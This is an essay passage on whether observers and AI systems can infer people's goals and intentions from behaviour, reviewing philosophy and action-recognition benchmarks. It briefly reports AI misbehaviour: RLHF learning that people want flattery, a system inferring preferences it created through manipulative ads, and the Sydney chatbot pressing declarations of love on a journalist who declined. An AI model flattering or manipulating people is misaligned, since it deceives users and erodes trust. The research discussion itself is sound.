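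Observers who already know a person's goal can also infer the person's beliefs from their actions. For example, professional tennis players want to win, so economists have used the direction of their serves to infer what the players believe about their chances.

These results hold only if the observer is right about the rest of the model. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied observers who are slightly wrong about how much the person values the future, or about how the world responds. On their scale, 0 means that two goals are equivalent and 1 means that they differ as much as possible. However small the observer's mistake, Skalse and Abate could not guarantee that the error in the inferred goal would be below 0.5, at which two goals are nearly unrelated. This is a worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

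In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) found a related limit for AI agents. Even a competent agent's past behaviour may only narrow down what it will do in a new setting. They imagine a medical system that has learned exactly how each of two treatments affects its patients. All its behaviour fits two different accounts of the disease, which favour opposite treatments for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed.

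### Whether shared psychology is enough

One could reply that none of this troubles anyone in a real station, because people are alike and know it. A good deal of evidence supports this. Liu and Spelke (2016) report that by the age of five, children work out what other people believe and want by assuming that those people planned their actions to gain the most. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which six-month-old infants treated simple human movements as aimed at a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

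Machines can acquire these assumptions from people. Someone who labels a clip "shoplifting" has already ruled out the possibility that the shopper was trying to pay and failing completely. A classifier trained on such labels adopts that judgement without having to represent it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to any system or person with only behaviour to go on, so it does not prove that training on labels must fail.

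The reply is weaker where people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite research from 1974 in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Observers from one culture may agree only because they share habits of explanation.

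Repeated mistakes cause more trouble. Suppose that a misleading sign sends a man away from platform 4 at five junctions in a row. An observer who treats each wrong turn as a separate slip, with a probability of 0.1, multiplies the odds against the platform by nine each time, reaching 59,049 to one in favour of the wrong goal after five turns. An observer who has seen the sign would not make this error. Similarly, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that when a model leaves out something relevant, the goal it infers can partly reflect people's beliefs and constraints. For example, if the model has no information about prams, a father who avoids the stairs because he is pushing one will seem to like long walks.

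Shared psychology is probably enough to identify the goal of most short, familiar acts that have a few obvious possible goals. It helps much less when the person has made a mistake that the observer doesn't know about, or when two motives would lead to the same action.

### Learning what people want by watching them

Some systems infer people's goals to serve them, so a wrong inference leads to wrong actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is its largest published use, in which researchers learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Most of the recommendations are for journeys like those in the data. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, the ambiguity that remains under a correct model is harmless as long as the environment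 stays the same, but an inferred goal is not guaranteed to serve people well in a new environment.

An assistant that acts for someone in new situations has a harder task. If it has no information about how the person plans, then whatever it does, its loss could be at least half the worst possible loss under some goal that fits the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that a system can cause the behaviour it learns from. If it shows people manipulative advertisements and they buy the product, it may infer that they really like it.

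Developers face a version of this problem when they train language models on people's choices between answers. They commonly treat a person's errors as random slips of a fixed size. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that this is inadequate because people's judgements are systematically biased. If people tend to choose flattering answers, more data will strengthen the system's mistaken inference that they want flattery.

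Watching for longer may not expose the bias. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a person who chooses repeatedly among options and has to discover how good each one is. A diner, for example, might perceive four in ten of her bad meals as good. A restaurant where half the meals are good will seem to her like one where 70 per cent are, and she will choose among restaurants exactly as an accurate diner would in a town with better food. Biechy and colleagues proved that a system with only the choices to go on can do no better than guess which of the two diners made them.

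They also showed that intervening can reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. If the system makes a favourite option fail several times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps going back. The drawback is that this test spoils several of the person's dinners. It is still unknown whether watching alone could ever reveal this bias.

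*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF* changes how rational a person is assumed to be when their judgement shows signs of bias. This improved what the system learned even when it detected bias imperfectly. The paper warns that it is paternalistic to let a language model decide what is true despite what people have explicitly told it. For example, the system might discount the judgement of someone who really did prefer a flattering answer.

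## What it would take to grasp the meaning of an action

A system trained on people's labels can copy many of their judgements about what others are doing. Critics of behaviour classifiers reply that copying a judgement isn't the same as grasping an action. Whether they are right depends on what "grasping" requires, and people may have at least four standards in mind:

1. giving the right label across varied contexts
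2. changing the label when a relevant fact changes, and because of that fact
3. giving an account of the act, and revising it when someone challenges it
4. taking part in the practice oneself

When the woman raises her arm in a saleroom, the first standard requires an observer to call this a bid, and to call the same movement at the bus stop a greeting. But if the auctioneer has just asked whether anyone at the back can't hear, she isn't bidding, even though the arm, the rostrum and the crowd are the same. An observer who relies on the rostrum will still call it a bid.

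Write $y(s)$ for the correct reading of a situation $s$, and $f(s)$ for the observer's label. The first standard requires $f(s) = y(s)$ in most of the situations that the observer meets. The second concerns pairs of situations, $s$ and $s'$, that differ in one fact, and requires

$$f(s) = y(s) \quad \text{and} \quad f(s') = y(s'),$$

whether or not that fact changes the correct reading. Someone who was right in every possible situation would pass this test too. But ordinary experience doesn't cover every situation, and in most salerooms an arm that goes up in front of a rostrum is a bid. Changing one fact at a time helps to show whether the observer relies on the fact that matters or on something that usually accompanies it.

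The third standard requires the observer to judge objections on their merits. If someone says that the woman was waving to her husband, the observer should want to know whether he was in the room and whether the auctioneer took her bid. An observer who accepts every objection, with or without a reason, meets this standard no better than one who accepts none.

Three imaginary cases illustrate how far these standards differ: a foreigner who has lived in the country for ten years, a five-year-old, and a saleroom clerk who knows nothing about auctions but has a rulebook. The rulebook tells him to write down a bid whenever someone raises an arm while a lot is open.

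| Standard | Foreigner | Child | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | Usually, except for some local signals | For greetings and games, but not auctions | Wherever the rules fit |
| Label follows the facts | Yes, if she knows that the fact matters | In games she knows | Only for facts in the rulebook |
| Account and revision | Yes | Seldom more than "because he wanted to" | Can cite the rule but not say when it goes wrong |
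| Taking part | Can bid, but can't vote in a general election | Greets people and plays | Makes bids official by recording them |

Taking part in a practice involves both skill and standing, but neither guarantees that someone can interpret what others do. A child greets people long before she can explain what a greeting is. An auction clerk has an official role, but he may mistakenly record a bid for a woman who can't hear. People can also understand a practice without having standing in it, as a foreigner can understand elections even though the law doesn't let her vote.

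The claim that classifiers can't reliably tell similar actions apart concerns only the first two standards. The best-known arguments against machine understanding mostly concern something else.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle criticised some researchers' conclusion that programs able to answer questions about stories understood those stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will say no, although the story doesn't say whether he did. Programs of this kind could give the same answer.

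Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching some symbols with others by their shape. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules so well that his answers look just like a native speaker's. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
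2. The man in the room does everything that the program does.
3. He understands no Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

One reply to the first premise is that a running program is also a physical process, and that cause and effect can link its symbols to the world, for example through a camera. Searle answered that the camera would only pass more symbols into the room. The best-known reply, which concerns the second premise, is that the man is only one part of the system, as a processor is one part of a computer, so the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics reply that the man need not understand everything that a system run in his head understands. Few people deny the third premise, but some deny that the man's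 ignorance of Chinese shows whether the system understands it.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle applied his reasoning about the story program to any computer simulation. It would therefore cover a neural network that processes video, since the man in the room would find a clip's pixel values as meaningless as the Chinese characters.

Even if Searle's argument succeeds, it doesn't support the view that classifiers will get actions wrong. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. As far as anyone outside could tell, the room would produce the right labels, change them when the facts changed, and produce good reasons for them when questioned. So if he is right, a machine could be perfectly reliable about actions it doesn't understand.

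### Learning meaning from form

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller give an argument that does predict mistakes by systems that learn only from text. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is what a speaker intends to convey with it, and understanding as the ability to work out $i$ from $e$.

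They illustrate the argument with two people who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and poses as one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but then the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has no useful advice.

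| Premise | Best reply |
|---|---|
| Meaning connects expressions to something outside language | Much of an expression's meaning may lie in its relations to other expressions |
| A system that learns from text meets only expressions | What people write depends on what they intend, and many systems also learn from images and human feedback |
| Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it | One side sometimes has enough structure to reveal the other |

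The first reply comes from conceptual role semantics, the theory that a word's meaning is the role it plays in thought. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Piantadosi and Hill apply this theory to language models. It adds that the related "stochastic parrot" argument, which holds that these models merely repeat text, works only if meaning depends on reference to an outside world. Many philosophers think it does, so the reply turns the disagreement into one about what meaning is, without resolving it.

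The third premise has a mathematical basis. Text shows how often expressions occur, which is

$$P(e) = \sum_i P(e, i),$$

and many different pairings of expressions with intentions give the same $P(e)$. If everybody swapped the words "left" and "right", most text would look much as it does now. This resembles the problem of the passenger who might be planning backwards, and extra assumptions can reduce it in the same way.

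*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model was never shown a board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves. Researchers could read the state of each of the 64 squares from its internal activity. When they altered this record so that a black disc became white, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is strong evidence that a learner can recover something outside its data. However, a list of moves determines the position of every disc, while a text or a film may fit several intentions.

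A classifier trained on labelled clips has an advantage over the octopus, because people's labels pair each recording with an action. Bender and Koller's argument therefore doesn't rule out that such a classifier can connect recordings with actions, though the classifier may copy the labellers' mistakes.

### Growing up in a society

Harry Collins, who with Kusch distinguished polimorphic from mimeomorphic actions, thinks that understanding belongs to social groups and that individuals acquire it through socialisation. According to a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute review of his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, he believes that deep learning, the method behind today's models, is fundamentally incapable of human-level language. Collins (2024) takes a more favourable view in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, saying that language models come closer to human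 socialisation than any earlier AI but miss its first stage.

That stage takes place at home, where a few trusted people speak to a child and call things by the same names every time. Collins speculates that children get their idea of truth from this consistency, and build their moral sense on it. Children meet written language later, at school, but a language model starts with it. Collins says the model is "not born into a society, it is born into a body of text", and that text comes from every group at once, including liars and cranks.

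The argument does not depend on consciousness. Collins imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and learns about the world only from the internet. Collins thinks the baby, though conscious, would never form a stable picture of the world.

The premise that understanding comes from groups is plausible for auctions and votes, though less so for simpler acts such as reaching for food. The premise that it has to start with speech at home is weaker, and Collins himself uses the word "speculate" when he proposes it. Elsewhere he argues that thorough immersion in a group's talk can replace practical experience. He spent 45 years studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, and twice passed as one of them in tests where he answered questions alongside a real physicist. If he is right, a critic may ask why a large amount of text can't replace some of that talk.

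Developers train models further on people's ratings of their answers, so the premise that models learn without guidance is only partly true. Collins calls this further training retrospective socialisation and regards it as a hand-made substitute for an upbringing. He accepts that a future machine might do better if it could follow speech, recognise objects and grow up in a family.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, report a small experiment that fits the second standard well. It uses the Monty Hall problem, a game show puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. A contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 20 language models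 what a contestant should do if the game took place after the apocalypse.

All 20 said to switch. None considered that survivors might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. A contestant who wants the goat should keep box A, which has a two in three chance of containing one. Collins and Thorne also collected 14 replies from people and excluded four of them. The other ten all mentioned that the goat might now be worth more.

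The contrast is striking but overstated. Two of the excluded replies were bare answers, and one of them was "yes", the answer the models gave. The people had just heard the original puzzle and its solution, which may have prompted them to look for what was different. The models are also a year and a half old. Collins and Thorne expect later models to pass, because people will have discussed the new puzzle online by then. If they are right, a correct answer to a puzzle that has been around for a while is no evidence of better reasoning, so a fair test needs a new puzzle each time. Collins tried one such variation on an older puzzle, in which goats left droppings on the way into their boxes. ChatGPT answered perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how.

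### Prediction by beliefs and desires

Daniel Dennett's view is nearly the opposite of Searle's. In what he called the intentional stance, people assume that something is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict what it will do. They do this with a chess computer as well as with a human opponent. Dennett held that this method works reliably on people, that it reveals patterns a purely physical description misses, and that being predictable in this way is all it takes to have beliefs and desires. On this view, an observer who can predict a person this way has found all there is to know about what that person believes and wants.

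The method often can't distinguish between two motives that lead to the same act. Dennett accepted this, and thought that if two interpretations predicted everything a person would do equally well, there might be no further fact about which was right. The two men at the pump aren't such a case, because only the one who is there for the wages would stop if his employer sent him home.

Dennett illustrated the claim about patterns with Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order shares, which the broker could have done with many other movements of the fingers or vocal cords, to the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed something real, however accurate their predictions are. So a system can be accurate and still fail by Dennett's standard. A classifier that recognises bids by the colour of the saleroom wall would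 miss a bid by telephone, because it doesn't detect what saleroom bids and telephone bids have in common.

Ned Block raised an objection to the claim that nothing more is needed. In 1981 he described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one. We could predict its behaviour from beliefs and desires as easily as a person's, but it seems to have neither. Dennett's defenders can answer that nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. Any real system that does well in new situations must use a more compact method, and researchers have begun to identify some of these methods.

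### Looking inside the models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal parts produce its output. Beckmann and Queloz use its results to distinguish three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of one thing. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers raised this feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding means keeping track of facts as they change, as the Othello model does.

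Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule. Researchers trained a small model on sums in which the numbers wrap around at 113, like hours on a clock. The model first memorised the examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method based on rotations around a circle and got nearly all the new sums right.

These findings count against the claim that a learned system has only surface patterns, but they don't show that a model will always use the better method it has. The Othello model seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then. A vision-language model might similarly encode what the auctioneer asked and still base its answer on the rostrum.

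The most relevant evidence concerns beliefs, because what people do depends on what they think is true. A woman who opens an empty drawer may be looking for keys that somebody has moved. Psychologists test reasoning about beliefs with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. They then ask where Sally will look for it. Language models usually answer correctly, but they could have memorised the story.

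Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, investigated how the model Qwen2.5-14B solves such a task. They studied its 1,920 attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on two matched stories, replaced a head's output in one story with its output from the other, and measured how far the answer shifted. One group of heads, in the middle layers, signals whether the character's belief still matches the world. A later group uses this signal to retrieve either the old location or the new one.

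The model uses much the same middle group of heads when the story is about an out-of-date photograph, or when a computer program keeps an old copy of a list. Effects across the heads correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, and at 0.90 between beliefs and code. A signal taken from the photograph stories changed the answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal from the belief stories did. The transfer was weaker in other directions. On code, the signal from beliefs had 36 per cent of the effect of code's own signal.

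This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on the relevant fact, as the second standard requires, and not on a memory of Sally and Anne. The mechanism doesn't seem to be specific to reasoning about minds, although Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the model has others that are. *Mechanist* (2026) reports distinct "belief heads" in a different family of models. People appear to have some dedicated mechanism, since one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. But none of the four standards requires an observer to have a particular kind of mechanism.

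The experiment has a more practical limitation as a guide to surveillance. Its stories state who saw what, whereas a model analysing video has to infer that the woman didn't see anyone move her keys.

### Thick descriptions at scale

A label such as "fighting" gives no account of an act that anyone could challenge, but a language model can at least write one. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that large organisations and platforms have so far been unable to represent what matters to people because they relied on thin descriptions, mostly standardised numbers. A music service can count the songs a listener skips, but it can't tell whether the listener was working or had friends round. Anthropologists and historians write thick descriptions that include such context, but there have never been enough of them to do it for millions of people. Kommers and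 colleagues think language models can now do part of this work.

Kommers and colleagues distinguish human meaning from semantic understanding. Semantic understanding, the subject of Searle's argument and of Bender and Koller's, concerns whether a model understands the words it produces. Human meaning is the significance that things have for people, including what a gesture or ceremony signifies in a community and what an individual finds worthwhile. They make claims only about human meaning. A model might help a hospital record why a patient wants to go home for a festival, even if Searle is right that it understands nothing.

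They list five challenges:

1. Meaning exists only in context, and a list of variables such as country and language can't replace that context.
2. No single interpretation is the true one, so a system should preserve several.
3. A good description needs both the people who live an experience and the distance of an outside analyst.
4. What something means is a different question from how meaningful it is.
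5. Meanings change, and describing them can help to change them.

Kommers and colleagues propose a method based on qualitative coding, which comes from social science. In qualitative coding, a researcher writes a definition of, say, angry punctuation, and assistants use it to score each message from 0 to 3. Under the proposal, models would write the definitions as well as apply them, and trained people would check a sample. The process still ends in a number, and Kommers and colleagues warn that it could hide standardisation instead of removing it.

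The proposal explains why organisations miss meaning better than it explains why classifiers do. A vision-language model also turns each clip into numbers, even if it can then answer in sentences. Kommers and colleagues report no experiment on whether such answers are accurate, and a fluent description of a silent clip may include a motive that nothing in the clip supports. Benschop and colleagues' system reduced its description of each clip to a single label. Showing the reviewer the description, with more than one reading where the clip allows it, would be closer to what Kommers and colleagues propose.

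A second paper, *Computational hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026), applies the theory of interpretation to testing such systems. Kommers and colleagues argue that models "do" interpretation, though not in the way people do, and that tests should be repeated over time, involve people, and measure the context as well as the output. Their examples are mostly texts and works of art, about which critics can disagree for centuries. Their advice on testing therefore suits surveillance labels that people can reasonably dispute, such as whether a clerk was mocking the boss, better than labels people usually agree on, such as whether a building was on fire.

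### Taking part in a conversation

Conversation is the practice machines most obviously take part in. In *Toward cultural interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2025) analyse a famous 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and a Microsoft chatbot code-named Sydney. They look for communicative competence, the ability to communicate in a way that suits the culture and the situation, and deliberately leave inner states out of the analysis.

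Jones and colleagues conclude from the chatbot's conversation with Roose that the model had learned cultural conventions as well as grammar. When the chatbot refused to reveal its code name, it apologised and gave a reason, as a polite person would. In an argument, it repeated Roose's sentence about vulnerability but changed "relationships" to "trust", and then accused him of breaking that trust. Before declaring its love for him, it asked whether it could tell him a secret, as people often do to prepare each other for a change of subject. Jones and colleagues propose combining linguistic anthropology with research on how models work internally, an approach they call cultural interpretability.

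One transcript, famous for being strange, can't show how often a chatbot gets such things right. In this one, the chatbot also failed conspicuously. It kept declaring its love after Roose turned it down and tried to change the subject. It followed the conventions of a conversation between lovers without responding properly to the fact that he wasn't having one.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a chatbot would not be a participant in a conversation even if it performed faultlessly. On this view, making a promise or a claim means being in a position where other people can demand reasons and impose penalties. Only the people in a conversation with a chatbot are in that position, and a more capable model would be no closer to it. Fenoglio accepts that no behavioural test could show otherwise, but leaves open whether future institutions might put machines in that position.

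This may well be right about promises, but it has little bearing on whether a machine can recognise one, just as a foreigner can recognise an election without being able to vote in it.

### Whether people do any better

One objection to all these arguments is that people also rely on surface patterns, since they can't see intentions directly. Viewers who guessed whether a hand would pour or drink used the height of the wrist, and a store detective looks at bags and glances. People also make some of the mistakes that critics fault machines for. Sahin and colleagues note that adults sometimes fail altered versions of the Sally and Anne story, and two of the ten people in Collins and Thorne's comparison got the odds wrong. Collins and Thorne decline to discuss whether human understanding might also consist of absorbing what others have said.

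The objection most weakens the first standard. If people use cues to label actions correctly, using cues can't by itself disqualify a machine, and the only question is how often people and machines are each right.

It has less effect on the second. People also start from cues, but someone who knows auctions will stop calling the raised arm a bid once they learn what the auctioneer asked. A classifier that can't revise its label in this way lacks an ability that people have, whatever that ability consists of, and tests can measure the difference.

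The third standard is somewhat less convincing because people often invent reasons. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by its quality and denied that position had mattered. A machine that gives a false explanation of its own label is therefore making an error that people also make. An account of somebody else's act is easier to check, because other people can compare it with the facts even if it doesn't describe how the observer reached it.

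The objection hardly affects the fourth standard, at least where taking part depends on a person's status. For example, a citizen who votes for a candidate because of his smile has still voted.

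## What tests of learned classifiers show

A classifier that labels a video "playing tennis" may be responding to the player's swing or only to the court. We can't tell which from its accuracy on ordinary videos, because people who swing tennis rackets are usually on tennis courts. Researchers investigate this by removing or altering one part of a recording and checking whether the label changes. These experiments test the third step of the argument, that a learned classifier has only surface patterns, and the fourth, that it therefore can't reliably tell similar-looking actions apart.

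### Videos with the people removed

In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) tested a network on Kinetics, a collection of about 300,000 short videos of 400 kinds of action. The network had been trained on the unaltered videos and labelled 74.5 per cent of them correctly. When grey boxes covered every person, it still labelled 38.7 per cent correctly, compared with the 0.25 per cent expected from random guessing.

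A second network, trained only on the videos with the people masked out, labelled 65.7 per cent of the original videos correctly. For some actions, leaving people out of the training data raised accuracy, from 86 to 94 per cent on "riding elephant" and from 62 to 72 per cent on "long jump".

The grey boxes moved with the people, so a trace of the movement remained. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez instead greyed out everything outside the boxes, the first network scored 45.7 per cent. It had therefore also learned something from what was inside the boxes, though this often included clues other than the person, such as the snow under a skier.

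These results support the third step, at least for the networks of 2019, but they count against the fourth. An elephant under someone is very good evidence that they are riding an elephant, and a classifier can use this evidence without registering anything the rider does. It will make mistakes only when the surroundings suggest the wrong action. If $m$ is the share of such videos, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-m)\,a_{\text{match}} + m\,a_{\text{mismatch}},$$

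where $a_{\text{match}}$ and $a_{\text{mismatch}}$ are the classifier's accuracy on the two kinds of video. A classifier that always names the usual activity for a place has an $a_{\text{match}}$ of 1 and an $a_{\text{mismatch}}$ of 0. If $m$ is 2 per cent, it will be 98 per cent accurate, but like the classifier that labelled every shopper a payer, it will miss all the unusual cases.

### Mimed actions

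A mime performs the movements of an action without its usual objects or setting. Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 YouTube clips of people miming 50 of the actions in the Kinetics dataset, and made sure that a human observer could recognise the actions. A network trained on the original Kinetics videos classified 8.6 per cent of the clips correctly. It classified a clip of someone pretending to play the piano on a cloth-covered table as "massage back", apparently because the table looked like a massage table.

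Besides the problem with the background, several of the 400 actions, such as eating different kinds of food, are hard to tell apart when mimed. Professional mimes also exaggerate, and the network correctly classified only 4.9 per cent of their clips, compared with 9.8 per cent of everyone else's.

Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, introduced a more controlled test called MIME. Two actors mimed actions such as playing the violin and shooting a basketball while a motion-capture system recorded their movements. The researchers transferred each movement to an animated figure, so they could change the figure, background or camera angle without changing the movement. They made ten versions of each of 86 mimes. Viewers either chose from four answers or described the action in their own words, and a program accepted a description if it was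 close enough in meaning to the correct label.

Sixty people and six vision-language models took the test. The table compares the people with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model that did best when the background was blank. Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent.

| Background | People, four options | People, own words | Gemini, four options | Gemini, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 99.6% | 89.5% | 52.3% | 19.8% |
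| Matching, such as a basketball court | 98.5% | 89.2% | 68.6% | 51.2% |
| Misleading, such as a living room | 99.2% | 93.4% | 37.2% | 12.8% |

The background made almost no difference to people, but when Gemini answered in its own words, its score was four times as high on a matching background as on a misleading one. The figure and its movement were the same each time, so the use of animation would not explain this difference, though the models may do worse on animated figures than on real people because they learned mostly from real footage.

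Cho and colleagues also had Gemini describe what it saw before answering, to find out where it went wrong. On a blank background, its description of the movement was only partly correct for 54 per cent of the mimes and completely wrong for another 16 per cent. For 13 per cent, it described the movement correctly but misinterpreted it. For example, it described a baseball pitch as a wind-up followed by a forward swing, but concluded that the person was bowling. So the model's main difficulty was in identifying what the body did, which comes before interpreting what the movement means. On misleading backgrounds, irrelevant details confused it about 24 per cent of the time, as when it took a figure climbing in front of a concert hall to be conducting an orchestra.

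Three worked examples raised the score of another model, GPT-4o mini, from 41.9 to 74.4 per cent when it chose from four options. When it answered in its own words, its score fell slightly, from 11.6 to 9.3 per cent. The examples may have helped it choose among answers more than they helped it recognise movements.

The labels in these tests are also odd, because the "correct" one names what the person is pretending to do. Someone who mimes a basketball shot is not shooting a basketball, just as a boy who parodies a wink is not sending a secret signal. A station classifier that labelled a mimed stabbing as a stabbing would pass such a test but raise a false alarm. Weinzaepfel and Rogez accept this point, and say that an ideal system would recognise the action and determine whether it was real.

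### People on the wrong background

Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and later models have done better on mimes, though much of the apparent gain comes from an easier test. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested the newer InternVL3-78B on the mime clips from 2019. It was right 66.6 per cent of the time, but it chose among only five actions, while the network that scored 8.6 per cent chose among 400. Zhou and colleagues also tested an older type of classifier both ways, and it scored 6.3 per cent with 400 options and 57.6 per cent with five. With five options each, the newer model was nine points better than the older classifier.

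They also used videos in which a person cut out of one scene appears in another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The five options included the person's action and the action that usually goes with the background. InternVL3-78B chose the person's action 45.7 per cent of the time, the background's action 48.4 per cent, and one of the other three about 6 per cent. The model therefore seems to have picked up evidence of both actions in many of the videos, and often to have given more weight to the wrong one.

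Instructions can change this weighting. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to consider only the person and ignore the background, it chose the background's action about five percentage points less often. An automatic search for better instructions reduced these errors by nearly ten points. Showing a model more frames of each video also helped, presumably because movement is easier to see across several frames. A larger model gave more correct answers but did not make fewer background errors.

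The effect of the background varies a great deal between actions. CLIP, a model that matches single images to text, labelled 89 per cent of the people pasted into weather-forecast studios as presenting the weather. It never made the equivalent mistake with backgrounds from clarinet videos, because people play the clarinet in many different places. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in computer-generated videos. Changing the background had little effect on "jog" or "cartwheel" but a large effect on "golf" and "celebrate", and an autumn park often led models to label the action "golf" whatever the figure was doing.

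Removing the background is a poor remedy. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on cut-out people, and it rarely named the action suggested by the background. But its accuracy on ordinary videos of 50 actions fell from 49.9 to 23.5 per cent, because removing the background also removed many useful clues.

People use such clues too. Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*, edited first-person videos of cooking to remove either the hands or the object they were handling. Eighteen people chose the right verb out of ten for 73.6 per cent of the original clips, 70.5 per cent of those with the hands removed and 63.9 per cent of those with the object removed. Dough that folds and flattens shows that someone is kneading it, even when the hands can't be seen. Models trained only on first-person video, by contrast,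 relied too much on the hands and could confuse kneading dough with picking it up.

So machines and people both rely on objects and surroundings, but in these experiments only the people could manage without them. They recognised nearly all the mimes on a blank background, and the wrong background did not mislead them.

### One action with several intentions

A good observer ignores the background when watching a mime, but in other cases needs it to tell what an action means. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the example in *IntentQA* of someone pointing at a cup. At a dinner table this may be a request for water, and beside a sink full of dirty cups it may be a request to wash up. In one of their videos, a man points to direct children's attention to a screen. In another, a player points to distract the children and win a game.

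Li and colleagues built a test around such cases, first published in 2023 and extended in September 2026. It has 16,297 questions about 4,303 videos of everyday life, each with five possible answers. Some questions are about why a person did something or how they achieved a purpose. Others are about what someone did before or after another action, where an unstated purpose links the two. The researchers looked for videos in which people performed the same action for different reasons.

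| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% |
| VGT, a video model | 51.27% |
| InstructGPT, a language model with no access to the video | 51.55% |
| GPT-4, also without the video | 54.59% |
| People | 78.49% |

The two language models received only the question and the five answers, not the video. When asked why a child put a spoon into his mouth, InstructGPT correctly chose "eat" over options such as "scoop food". It failed on a question about why a girl cried after taking off her first sock. It chose the answer that she didn't want to give the sock to someone, but the video shows that she had hit her foot on the ground.

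We can estimate roughly how many questions the text gives away. Suppose that InstructGPT could work out the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guessed the rest at random. Then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{5} = 0.5155,$$

which gives a $k$ of about 0.39. The real division is less tidy, because the text will often rule out some answers and leave others. Even so, about two in five questions seem to need no video at all.

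VGT's score of 51.27 per cent is therefore no evidence that it understood intentions from the videos. It may have used the videos, since the two models may have answered different questions correctly, but we can't tell from its total score. A fairer way to measure what the video contributes is to give one model the same questions with and without it. Even a written description of each video, produced by another model, raised GPT-4's score from 54.59 to 63.21 per cent.

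The score without video also underestimates how well the questions can be answered from the text alone, because InstructGPT and GPT-4 had no special training for this test. A model trained on the test's 12,119 practice questions could also learn patterns in the correct answers, for instance that they are often more specific than the wrong ones.

### Altering the answers

Li and colleagues suspected that models were matching words to pictures without inferring the purpose of the action. To test this, they replaced one of the wrong answers with a slightly altered copy of the right one. In one example, a woman walks back towards a stroller. The right answer is "to push stroller" and the altered one is "to drive stroller". The table shows the results when they changed the verb to one with a very similar meaning.

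| | Original answers | With the altered answer | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.5% | 76.2% | 3.0% |
| Li and colleagues' full system, with GPT-4 | 64.8% | 59.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen, a vision-language model | 55.9% | 50.3% | 10.0% |
| Li and colleagues' video model alone | 54.5% | 46.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4 without the video | 54.6% | 54.0% | 1.0% |

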